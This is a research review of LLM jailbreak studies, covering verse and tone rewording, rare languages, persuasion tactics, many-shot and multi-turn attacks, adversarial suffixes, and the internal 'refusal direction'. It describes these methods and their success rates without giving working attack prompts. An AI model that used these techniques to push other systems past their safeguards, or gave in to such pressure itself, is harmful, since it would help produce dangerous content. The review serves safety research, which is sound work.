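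"Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models" compares how models respond to harmful prompts in prose and in verse. DeepSeek-R1 turned 1,200 prompts from the MLCommons AILuminate benchmark into verse, using five handwritten poems as examples of style. Every model answered each version once, and three judge models voted on whether the answer was unsafe. The average rate of unsafe answers rose from 8.08% for prose to 43.07% for verse. The increase was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek's models and 57 for Google's, but only 7 for OpenAI's and 3 for Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 2.27% to 0.60%, so "universal" in the title is an overstatement.

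In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) tested which features of a poem affect whether a model refuses. They took poems that had jailbroken Qwen3-14B and removed devices such as alliteration, rhyme, metre and imagery, first one at a time and then in combination. They also added the same devices to prose requests that the model had refused. Each test used 30 pairs of poems and prose prompts. On average, adding or removing a single device changed the outcome in about 16% of cases.

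Removing rhyme made the model refuse 5 of the 30 poems, and adding rhyme to the prose made it answer 7 of the 30 requests unsafely. In all seven, the researchers had to replace explicit words to make the rhyme. When they tested vocabulary separately, putting the explicit words back into the poems and taking them out of the prose consistently changed the outcomes. They conclude that no single device is necessary or sufficient. They think poems work through an accumulation of irregularities, combined with the absence of words the model has been trained to refuse.

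The study lacks a control for its 16% figure. Heverin's experiments showed that ordinary rewording sometimes reverses a refusal, so some of these changes might have occurred after any edit of the same size. Rewriting the poems while keeping their poetic devices would show how many.

The large experiment probably changed more than the style, too. Bisconti and colleagues say the instruction was to preserve the original request without making it more harmful. But the conversion instruction that Sorokoletova and colleagues print, for what appears to be the same set of poems, also required DeepSeek-R1 to disguise the request and ask for practical guidance. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, and neither study reports a control for length. In a separate set of 20 pairs that people labelled, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to seven poems and six prose versions. That set is too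 small to rule out a substantial effect of verse, but much of the increase in the larger set could come from the disguise and the milder vocabulary.

Sorokoletova and colleagues also examined the model's attention while it wrote its answers. A classifier using summaries of the attention patterns distinguished poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy, but within either format it predicted whether an answer would be unsafe with only about 66% accuracy. The model evidently processes verse differently from prose. The test provides little evidence about whether the model recognises the harm, because that information may be in parts of the hidden states that attention patterns don't reflect.

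### Checking that the meaning survives

Restyling a request may slightly change its meaning. A question about how people did something in the past can be a real question about history, and a general account would be a reasonable answer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed that OpenAI's o1 models often replied to past-tense questions with generic information that would be less useful to an attacker. Some apparent failures to refuse may therefore be correct readings of a milder request.

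Researchers can check whether restyling a request also made it milder by rewriting it back into plain language. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, had GPT-4.1 rewrite harmful requests in 11 tones, such as fearful, curious or polite, and then remove the tone. On requests from HarmBench, Llama-3.3-70B gave harmful answers to 10.5% of the originals, 63.0% of the toned versions and 14.0% of the neutralised ones. If adding a tone had made the requests much milder, removing it should not have lowered the rate so far.

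However, the study counts harmful answers rather than refusals, so the rate would also have fallen if GPT-4.1 had softened the requests while neutralising them. The 63.0% also appears to count a request as successful if any of the 11 tones worked, since no single tone averaged more than 13.8% across the 16 models on the same requests. Much of the increase may come from the extra attempts.

Poor comprehension can make a model look safer than it is. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that some small models resisted poetry because they could not work out what the poem asked for. An experimenter can test this by asking the model, in a separate conversation, to restate the request in plain words, and by counting refusals, useful answers and irrelevant answers separately. If a model restates the harmful request correctly and answers the poem usefully, but refuses the plain version, then neither milder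 meaning nor poor comprehension is a good explanation for the difference.

### Rare languages and encodings

Two studies of prompts in languages with little online text found very different rates of harmful answers. In 2023, Deng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 83% of requests in Swahili, according to *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026). Marx and Dunaiski translated 47 harmful prompts into four African languages and tested seven commercial models from 2024 and early 2025. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language, and its highest rate was 17.4%, in isiZulu. Language affected how often the answers were irrelevant or nonsensical, but had no statistically significant effect on how often they were harmful.

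*LSR* (2026) seems to contradict this. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English but only 35–55% in four West African languages. *LSR* used only 14 prompts per language, so 35% is about five refusals. The two results may also be compatible, because one study counts harmful answers and the other counts refusals, and a confused answer is neither.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) separates refusals from failed answers. In four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to an average of 52.7% in four lower-resource languages. Refusals stayed near 25% while failed answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, so the drop in harmful answers came from reduced capability rather than greater caution. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports a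 similar problem in Yoruba and recommends publishing comprehension rates beside refusal rates. Gemini 2.0 Flash did well on both measures there, so a model can understand a lower-resource language and still resist harmful requests in it.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) studied whether three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters represent harmfulness in their hidden states. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten widely used languages and 43.9% in six rare ones, such as Khmer and Yoruba. A direction in the hidden states, computed from the widely used languages, still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in the rare languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most cases. But harmful requests in the rare languages scored lower along this direction, and the researchers had to add more of it to make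 the models refuse.

The paper's title is therefore too strong, because the representation of harm was weaker but still present. Aziz and colleagues also recorded only whether the models refused, so the models may have given useless answers to some of the requests they did not refuse.

Encodings have lost most of their effect on the newer models that researchers have tested. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) applied fixed transformations, including encodings, ciphers and role-play templates, to 7,826 harmful requests. These succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5, with nearly 47,000 attempts on each model. An automated attacker that kept rewriting its prompts in response to the model's answers succeeded on 8.5% of the requests with Opus 4.8 and 5.0% with Fable 5.

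The results for fixed transformations suggest that developers have covered the familiar formats, but they don't show that models now refuse based on what a request means. Franco tested the models as commercial services, so external filters may have contributed to the low rates. During the adaptive attack, Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of the attempts.

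## How persuasion, extra tasks and earlier conversation change refusal

Changing how a request is worded can change what it asks for. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the request fixed and adding other text, such as flattery, an unrelated instruction or an earlier exchange. If the model then answers a request it had refused, the reason can't be that the request became milder. The added text may still change what the model infers about who is asking and why, so these experiments also need careful controls.

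### Persuasion techniques that work on people

People are more likely to agree to a request from an expert, a relative or someone who has done them a favour. The psychologist Robert Cialdini groups such influences into seven principles: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity. He co-authored two studies from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, that tested whether these principles also work on language models.

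In the pilot for *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini on two requests, one to call the user a jerk and one to explain how to synthesise lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. For each of seven persuasion principles, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control meant to match it in length, tone and context. In the authority pair, for example, the user claimed that a famous AI developer had promised the model would help, while in the control the promise came from someone who knew nothing about AI. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times with each request, for a total of 28,000 conversations. The model complied in 33.3% of conversations with the control prompts and 72.0% with the persuasive ones.

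The effect was smaller in follow-up tests. With three other insults and two other drugs, persuasion raised compliance by an average of 28 percentage points. With the larger GPT-4o, 22 of the 49 combinations of request and principle were uninformative, because the model either always complied with the control or never complied with either version. In the rest, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%.

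The main study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), used three models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers asked how to synthesize six regulated substances from different categories, such as opioids and steroids. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and version, or 126,000 in all. A judge model classified each response as a refusal, a partial answer that withheld details such as quantities, or a full answer. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people checked a sample of 70 conversations and that their ratings correlated with the judge's at about 0.73.

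The table shows compliance with the control prompt, then with the persuasive one. The 2026 figures are averages over the three models and six substances.

| Principle | Insult, 2025 | Lidocaine, 2025 | Six substances, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 95.2% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | 18.8% → 100% | 0.7% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% | 19% → 26% |
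| Reciprocity | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% → 85.1% | 47.9% → 77.0% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | 90.4% → 95.8% | 1.0% → 17.5% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% | 23% → 45% |
| All | 28.1% → 67.4% | 38.5% → 76.5% | 35.3% → 51.3% |

Persuasion raised compliance in all three newer models with every principle tested, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Some effects on individual models were very large. According to the business school publication Knowledge at Wharton, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained how to make a steroid 6% of the time when a stranger asked in the prompt's short scene, and 66% of the time when a sister asked.

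However, the wording of the control prompts, which the researchers intended to be neutral, affected compliance about as much as the strongest persuasion technique did. In the pilot, GPT-4o mini explained how to synthesise lidocaine 0.7% of the time in the control for commitment, where the user simply asked. It complied 99.9% of the time in the control for liking, where the user praised human beings, asked for a favour and mentioned having a chemistry question. Praising the model instead made no difference.

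In the 2026 study, compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, a spread more than twice as large as the average effect of persuasion. The plain request succeeded 47% of the time, more often than the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity or unity. On average, it did slightly better than a request from a user posing as the model's sister. In the control, a stranger who approaches a student for a drug synthesis may look suspicious, and making her a relative may only remove that suspicion. The matched pairs show that the cues matter, but not that adding persuasion to a plain request makes it more likely to succeed.

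Two design choices also limit how far the result applies. The researchers picked substances that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain. This makes effects easier to detect but gives little evidence about requests that models refuse firmly. The researchers also had to make their prompts subtler for the newer models. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance falls sharply when a model detects a persuasion tactic, so they hid the time pressure in a long list of routine system information. The 21 increases therefore came from carefully chosen prompts, and cruder attempts at persuasion could reduce compliance.

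### What "parahuman" means

Meincke and colleagues call this behaviour "parahuman", meaning that models act in ways that closely mimic human motivation and behaviour, though they do not claim that models have feelings. In their explanation, models learn these patterns from the many passages of human text in which credentials, praise or favours come before agreement, and human raters then strengthen them by rewarding polite and cooperative answers. Geng and colleagues give a similar explanation for models' apparent deference to rank when instructions conflict.

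The paper thus explains its results largely as imitation, and it is not obvious what the term "parahuman" adds. The term would be useful if models had something like stable human motives, because psychology could then predict how they respond to new cues. The results support this only in part. Every principle had some effect, but the size of the effect depended heavily on how the researchers worded the principle. In the pilot's follow-up tests, commitment consistently had the strongest effect, while the order of the other principles changed from one request to another.

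In Dolan's interview, Meincke and Shapiro said that models are more likely to comply if told that a survey of people recommends it, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. The pilot paper had suggested that models might act as if they wanted to fit in with other language models, but then the survey of AIs should have worked. The difference also fits imitation better, since a model could have learned the pattern from text about people. However, the pilot's social-proof prompt for insults cited the behaviour of other language models and raised compliance by five points, so the effect may depend on the model.

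Some of the effect may come from evidence in the prompt that the request is harmless. If students commonly study a synthesis, a question about it is more likely to be harmless, and a sensible human reader would take that into account. Flattery and favours give no such information about the user's purpose. In 2026 they had the smallest effects, adding 7 points each, while social proof added 19 and unity 22. This is only weak evidence, because Meincke and colleagues warn that the wording of each prompt matters too much to rank the principles. A better test would vary the social pressure in a prompt without changing how innocent the request looks.

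### Whether less sycophantic models refuse more

If models give in to social pressure because they are too eager to please, making them less eager should strengthen refusal. Wang, Zou and Wu tested this in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), using Qwen3.5 base models with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters. They first used a sparse autoencoder to find the internal feature that best separated flattering or validating answers from independent answers to the same questions.

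They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones while adding the feature's direction to the hidden states. Once they removed the direction, the models were less sycophantic than after ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. The added direction had already supplied part of the sycophancy in the examples, so training did less to build it into the weights.

This did little to make models refuse plain harmful requests more often. In the largest model, the rate of sycophantic answers was 53.5 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, but the refusal rate was only 1.7 points higher. In the smallest model, the sycophancy rate was 43.0 points lower, but the refusal rate also was 7.1 points lower. Adding randomly chosen features during training sometimes improved refusal just as much.

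The results were different when Wang and colleagues added social pressure to the same 296 requests. They ended each request with an expression of praise, trust, dependence or disappointment and a demand for a direct answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic answers lowered refusal of these requests by 7.8, 25.3 and 27.7 points in the three models, from smallest to largest. Selected models trained with the added direction refused 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points more often than the ordinarily fine-tuned ones. The largest model's gain was about five times its gain on plain requests.

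Eagerness to please therefore seems to matter mainly when a prompt appeals to it. But the prompts also explicitly demanded an answer, so the training may have changed how the models respond to that demand rather than to the praise or disappointment. Testing the social cue and the demand separately would settle this. The researchers had also made these models sycophantic on purpose, and much of the benefit came from undoing this. Only the smallest model ended up refusing more under pressure than it had before any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues describe some of the training recipes as exploratory.

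### Adding an irrelevant instruction

Added text can reduce refusal without any social pressure. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* (ICML 2026) reports that adding neutral instructions made models of several types and sizes less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Competing objectives would explain why an extra instruction makes refusal less likely, because a full refusal would leave a legitimate task undone. Mismatched generalisation would also explain it if safety training contained few harmful requests with other tasks attached. The size of the effect probably depends on the instruction, since the neutral greeting in Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's 2023 experiments barely raised GPT-4's compliance.

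The study also steered a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. A direction computed from prompts without extra instructions was not enough to restore refusal when the prompt contained a neutral instruction. Directions related to instructions, but not to refusal, did restore it. This suggests that the extra instruction changes how the model represents the prompt, beyond weakening a fixed refusal signal. But steering along these directions might restore refusal simply by disrupting how the model handles the extra task.

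Researchers who compare a jailbreak only with the plain request may attribute an effect to the jailbreak's content when any added instruction would have had the same effect. Role play, for instance, usually includes instructions about a character as well as a fictional setting. Adding irrelevant text of the same length to the plain request controls for this only if the text includes an instruction.

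### Many examples of compliance

An attacker can also invent an earlier conversation. In many-shot prompting, a single prompt contains up to hundreds of made-up exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the question that the attacker wants answered. Anil and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested this on models including Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. They found that its effectiveness follows a power law in the number of examples. In simplified form,

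NLL(n) ≈ C·n^(−α)

where n is the number of examples and NLL is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a harmful answer. C and α are positive constants that depend on the model and the task. A lower NLL means a more probable answer, and on a graph with logarithmic axes the relationship is a straight line.

An example with invented values shows why a few examples can seem to have no effect. If C is 16 and α is 0.5, four examples give an NLL of 8, which is a 0.03% probability of a harmful answer. Each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the NLL, so the probability rises to 1.8% with 16 examples, 14% with 64 and 37% with 256. A tester who stopped at 16 examples might conclude that the model was safe, although the probability was already rising. Schaeffer, a co-author, likewise says that small numbers of examples usually fail and that harmful answers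 become more likely as the number grows.

The usual explanation for many-shot jailbreaking is in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. A model that receives several English sentences with French translations will probably translate the next sentence as well. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* reports that performance on harmless tasks follows the same kind of power law as the jailbreak. A general ability to continue patterns can therefore produce the effect without any special flaw in refusal. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated the power law on Llama 3.1 8B.

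Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, propose that models learn from examples approximately as Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose the text could come from only two kinds of assistant, one that complies with harmful requests and one that refuses them. Then

odds of the compliant assistant = prior odds × r^n

where r is how many times more probable each example is if the assistant is the compliant kind. If safety training has reduced the prior odds to one in a million and r is 2, then 20 examples make the two kinds about equally likely. Making the prior odds a thousand times smaller would raise the number needed by only about ten.

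This two-assistant version simplifies Arora and colleagues' full law, which also includes a term for how efficiently the model learns and fits experiments with GPT-2 models as accurately as earlier scaling laws. The simple version helps explain why safety training might only postpone the problem. Schaeffer says that fine-tuning against many-shot prompts merely increased the number of examples an attacker needed, as one would expect if training lowered the prior odds but left r unchanged.

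*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) compares the effect of the harmful examples to that of fine-tuning, and proposes adding one demonstration of safe behaviour as a defence. If one demonstration can offset hundreds of harmful ones, models must give some examples far more weight than others, which the simple formula doesn't allow.

In-context learning may also account for the commitment effect in the Wharton studies. The persuasive prompts began with an easier request of the same kind, such as a milder insult, and the model complied with it before receiving the target request. People act consistently partly because they remember making a commitment, but a language model only receives the earlier messages as text. If it is continuing a pattern, a forged answer to the easier request should work about as well as a genuine one. The control for commitment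 had no earlier exchange, so the studies also can't show whether an unrelated question and answer would have increased compliance.

### History or extra attempts

In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker sends a series of messages and can adapt each one to the model's replies. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) compared such attacks with single prompts on 15 closed models. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models. The table shows attack success rates for seven of the configurations.

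| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

A model's resistance to single prompts is a poor guide to its resistance in conversation. But we can't conclude from these figures that earlier messages weaken refusal, and Conley and Chang say their comparison is not causal. The multi-turn attacks had a longer history, but they were also worded differently and gave the attacker feedback. The drop in the Nova models' rates suggests that the two sets of attacks also differed in difficulty, because longer conversations alone should not have protected these models.

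Extra attempts are a particular problem for such comparisons. An attacker who sends five messages has five chances to get an answer, even if the model ignores everything that came before. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn methods under the same limits on turns, retries and sampled strategies. These limits substantially changed the ranking of the methods, as did changing the judge. A high success rate therefore partly reflects how much searching the attacker was allowed to do. With these conditions fixed, how each method generated its prompts accounted for most of the remaining variation.

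*MultiBreak* (2026) compares single adversarial prompts with multi-turn dialogues aimed at the same kinds of harm, allowing one attempt with each to control for retries. The dialogues succeeded more often. However, a separate automated method generated the single prompts, so the two conditions differed in wording as well as in conversation history.

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, kept the wording fixed. They took successful attacks, deleted the earliest messages and sent the remaining ones, unchanged, in a new conversation where the model wrote new replies. They define the effective horizon as

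H = min{k : score of the last k messages ≥ original score − ε}

where ε is a small allowed drop in the attack's score. If the last two messages of a five-message attack are enough, H is 2 and the ratio of H to the original length is 0.4.

For two-message attacks, the average ratio was 0.73 with one attack method and 0.68 with another. The ratio for each of these attacks is 0.5 if only the last message was needed and 1 if both were, so more than half needed only the last message. Longer attacks averaged about 0.5 to 0.6. The largest test of five-message attacks, with 111 successes, averaged 0.51, or between two and three messages.

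Many early messages therefore seem to help the attacker find an effective wording but are not needed once the attacker has it. Some history still matters, since most of the longer attacks could not have averaged a ratio of 0.5 if the last message had always been enough. The measure may underestimate how much history matters, because it uses the shortest sequence that reaches the required score, and a lucky reply to a short sequence can lower H. Replaying each sequence many times would show how often this happens.

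This design separates the history an attack needs from the search that produced it. A simpler experiment would isolate the effect of history on refusal by sending the same final message equally often with its real history, with no history, and with an unrelated conversation of the same length. The unrelated conversation would show whether length alone affects refusal.

Earlier conversation also affects how a model represents its own answers. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined Crescendo, a method that begins with harmless questions and escalates gradually. The researchers compared the model's hidden states for the same harmful answer after the full conversation and after a single direct request. After the full conversation, the hidden states were more like those for harmless examples than harmful ones, and the shift grew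 as the researchers included more earlier turns. Extra attempts cannot explain this shift, because the answer was the same each time. But the comparison doesn't establish that the shift causes the model to comply.

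## The internal signal that produces a refusal

To test whether a change in hidden states causes a model to comply, researchers need to know which part of the hidden states produces refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They found one direction in each model's hidden states that controlled whether the model refused.

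### One direction in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model. They recorded the hidden states at the role tags between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. For each layer and each of these tags, they computed

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

where μ is the average hidden state over instructions of that kind. This gave them many candidate directions for each model. Using a separate set of instructions, they chose the candidate that was best at causing refusals when added and preventing them when removed, with little other effect on the model.

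They then tested the chosen direction, r, on new requests. Adding r to the hidden states at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the component along r at every layer and token, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. Adding the direction was therefore enough to produce refusals, and the models' usual refusals depended on it.

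The effect was fairly specific to refusal. When the researchers made the removal permanent by editing the weights, scores on knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed. Accuracy fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, some of which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. But the edit didn't always make models comply. The edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without a system prompt and only 22.6% with its default one.

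The name "refusal direction" describes what r does, but what r represents is less clear. The two sets of instructions differ in harmfulness, so r could represent harm or danger rather than a decision to refuse. Later work has found evidence of a separate harmfulness direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reduces this ambiguity by comparing prompts the model refused with prompts it did not, and it still checks the resulting direction by adding and removing it.

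### How adversarial suffixes weaken the signal

An adversarial suffix is a short string, usually meaningless to people, that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version that most researchers study. A program searches for tokens that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing, using estimates of how each change to the suffix would affect that probability. The search needs access to a model's weights, but the suffixes it finds often work on other requests and sometimes on other models. They are useful for studying refusal because they leave the original request unchanged.

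Arditi and colleagues examined one adversarial suffix on one model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. With no suffix, the model's hidden states at the last token before the answer aligned strongly with the refusal direction, and random suffixes didn't change this. The adversarial suffix reduced the alignment to about the level of harmless instructions.

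They also looked at the eight attention heads, of the several that run in parallel in each layer, that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally drew mainly on the harmful instruction. With the adversarial suffix, they drew on the suffix instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped. The suffix seems to have worked by diverting attention from the request, but Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to generalise from a single suffix on a small model.

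Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B. They measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to what attention brings to the last token before the answer:

share of S = (a_S · a) / (a · a)

Here a is the total attention output at that token in a given layer, and a_S is the part that comes from the tokens in S. The tokens' shares add up to 1. Adversarial suffixes had shares more than 1.5 times those of other added text, while the share of the harmful instruction fell almost to zero in some layers. Handwritten jailbreaks did not dominate attention to this extent, so they probably work in some other way.

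Blocking attention from the suffix to the role tags that precede the answer made nearly all of 1,000 sampled successful jailbreaks fail. Most still failed when the answer was prefilled with agreeing text, so the suffix does more than produce an agreeable opening. Conversely, patching the attention outputs at these tags from successful attacks into failed ones made most of the failed attacks succeed. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have larger shares, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in one of the most predictive layers.

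Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested the link to the refusal direction in four models. For each model, they optimised 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried them on the other requests. They define a suffix's push as

push = h·r − h′·r

where h is the hidden state without the suffix and h′ is the hidden state with it. Suffixes with a larger push worked on other requests more often. Requests that were less aligned with r to begin with were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between the two requests predicted little, explaining at most 4.8% of the variation in outcomes.

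These results extend Arditi and colleagues' observation well beyond one suffix. But r does not seem to be the whole explanation, because movement at right angles to it also predicted success, though less strongly and not equally in every model.

### Whether there is only one direction

Arditi and colleagues' tests show that one direction can control refusal, but they don't show that it is the only one. If a refusal needs several signals at once, removing any one of them will prevent it, so each will pass the removal test.

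Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for more directions by optimisation. They started with random vectors and adjusted them until adding one caused refusals and removing it prevented them, while answers to harmless requests stayed nearly the same. They also looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination

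r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where b₁ to bₙ are directions at right angles to one another, no λ is negative and at least one is positive. Every direction in the cone should control refusal. A single refusal direction is a cone with n = 1.

Researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, checking each cone with 256 randomly chosen directions. Five is approximate, because the least effective directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions rose, especially in smaller models.

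Directions at right angles may still belong to one mechanism, because later layers can mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one such direction, the hidden states in later layers became less aligned with another direction. They therefore looked for directions that barely affected each other at any layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together prevented more refusals than removing the direction found by averaging.

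This is good evidence against a single direction, but optimisation can find directions that affect refusal under steering and play no part in the model's response to ordinary prompts. To check, the researchers optimised suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions, which jailbroke the model 36% of the time. Text can therefore affect that direction, but because these suffixes were designed to suppress it, the result doesn't show that other jailbreaks do so. The new directions may also be less distinct than they seem, because the optimisation used example answers from models steered along the averaged direction.

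Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared refusals made for different reasons. They computed 11 directions from groups of prompts that a model might decline, such as harmful requests, incomplete questions, and questions that assume the model is human. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between pairs of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

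Yet adding almost any of the 11 directions made three models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording. Directions from questions that treat the model as human produced refusals stressing that it isn't, and those from incomplete questions produced brief expressions of confusion. Overlap between the directions makes the similar refusal rates less surprising. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, steering along one also moves the hidden state half as far along the other.

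The directions differed more clearly when they were removed. Removing a direction averaged over prompts from all 11 groups prevented 70–87% of refusals, while removing a direction from a single group usually prevented far fewer. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core, with additional parts for particular kinds of refusal. Their figures for single groups need caution because removing the main safety direction prevented only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals in the pooled test, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse.

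### Whether different jailbreaks work in the same way

If several directions can control refusal, different jailbreak methods may act on different ones. Kirch, Field and Casper (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts on Gemma-7B, using 35 attack methods and 300 harmful prompts. They trained probes to predict from the prompt's hidden states whether an attempt would succeed. A linear probe was right 93% of the time on new attempts using the same methods. When they tested the probe on a method left out of its training data, accuracy averaged 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

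Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks succeed through different features of the prompt. But success rates varied widely between attack methods. The median was 4%, while a prompt with five invented dialogues succeeded 83% of the time. A probe trained to predict success could therefore do well just by identifying the method. It would then fail on an unfamiliar method even if all the attacks had the same effect on refusal. Training on equal numbers of successes and failures from each method would remove this shortcut.

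They also argue that the features are nonlinear, meaning that no single direction captures them. A nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one in both tests, so their evidence comes from steering. Steering with the nonlinear probe raised the rate of harmful answers from 17% to 74%, while steering with the linear probe raised it only to 26%. The nonlinear method also recalculated its changes in many small steps, which may account for some of its advantage.

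In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) used probes trained on plain harmful and harmless requests to track seven kinds of jailbreak through the layers of five Llama and Vicuna models. In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classified most jailbreaks as safe. In later layers, the results varied by kind of jailbreak. In the final layers of Llama-2 7B, the probes still classified jailbreaks disguised as coding tasks or nested stories as safe, but classified those from two automated rewriting methods as harmful.

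The early-layer result is weak evidence that jailbreaks share a mechanism, because the probes became highly accurate on plain requests only around the tenth layer. The late-layer differences are more informative, but it is unclear what they measure. When He and colleagues mapped two of their three kinds of probe direction onto the model's vocabulary, they got words such as "Sure" and "cannot", so these probes may have detected how the answer was about to begin rather than whether the request seemed harmful.

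### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Averages over many prompts may hide why a particular jailbreak worked. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) introduced LOCA, a method that examines one jailbreak at a time. It starts with a request the model refuses and a jailbroken version it answers, then searches for the fewest internal changes that restore the refusal.

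Each change is a narrow form of activation patching. At one token, LOCA takes the component of the jailbreak's hidden state along one sparse-autoencoder feature and replaces it with the component from the refused prompt. The prompts usually differ in length, so LOCA first repeats or skips tokens of the plain request to pair them with those of the jailbreak. It then works in a loop:

1. Compare the probabilities that the two prompts give for the first token of the answer, using the KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical.
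2. Estimate how every available change would affect the divergence.
3. Make the change with the largest estimated reduction.
4. Recalculate the estimates with that change in place, and repeat.

The estimate for each token and feature is

estimated effect = (g · v) × ((h₀ − h) · v)

where v is the feature's direction, h₀ and h are the hidden states from the refused prompt and the jailbreak, and g is the gradient of the divergence with respect to h. The first factor is how sensitive the divergence is to movement along v, and the second is how far the patch would move the hidden state.

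On average, LOCA needed about six changes to restore the first token of the refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, nine in Gemma-3-27B, ten in Qwen3-8B and twelve in Gemma-2-2B. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted to this task, often failed even after 20 changes. Both methods average part of their estimate over all the tokens and choose every change at the start. Versions of LOCA with these restrictions also did worse, which suggests that the restrictions explain much of the gap.

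In Llama's early layers, the changes fell mostly within the user's message. In the middle layers, they shifted towards punctuation and the role tags before the answer, where Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction. Pairing the tokens at random worked about as well as pairing them in order, so the patches probably carry general information about the refused request rather than the meaning of particular words.

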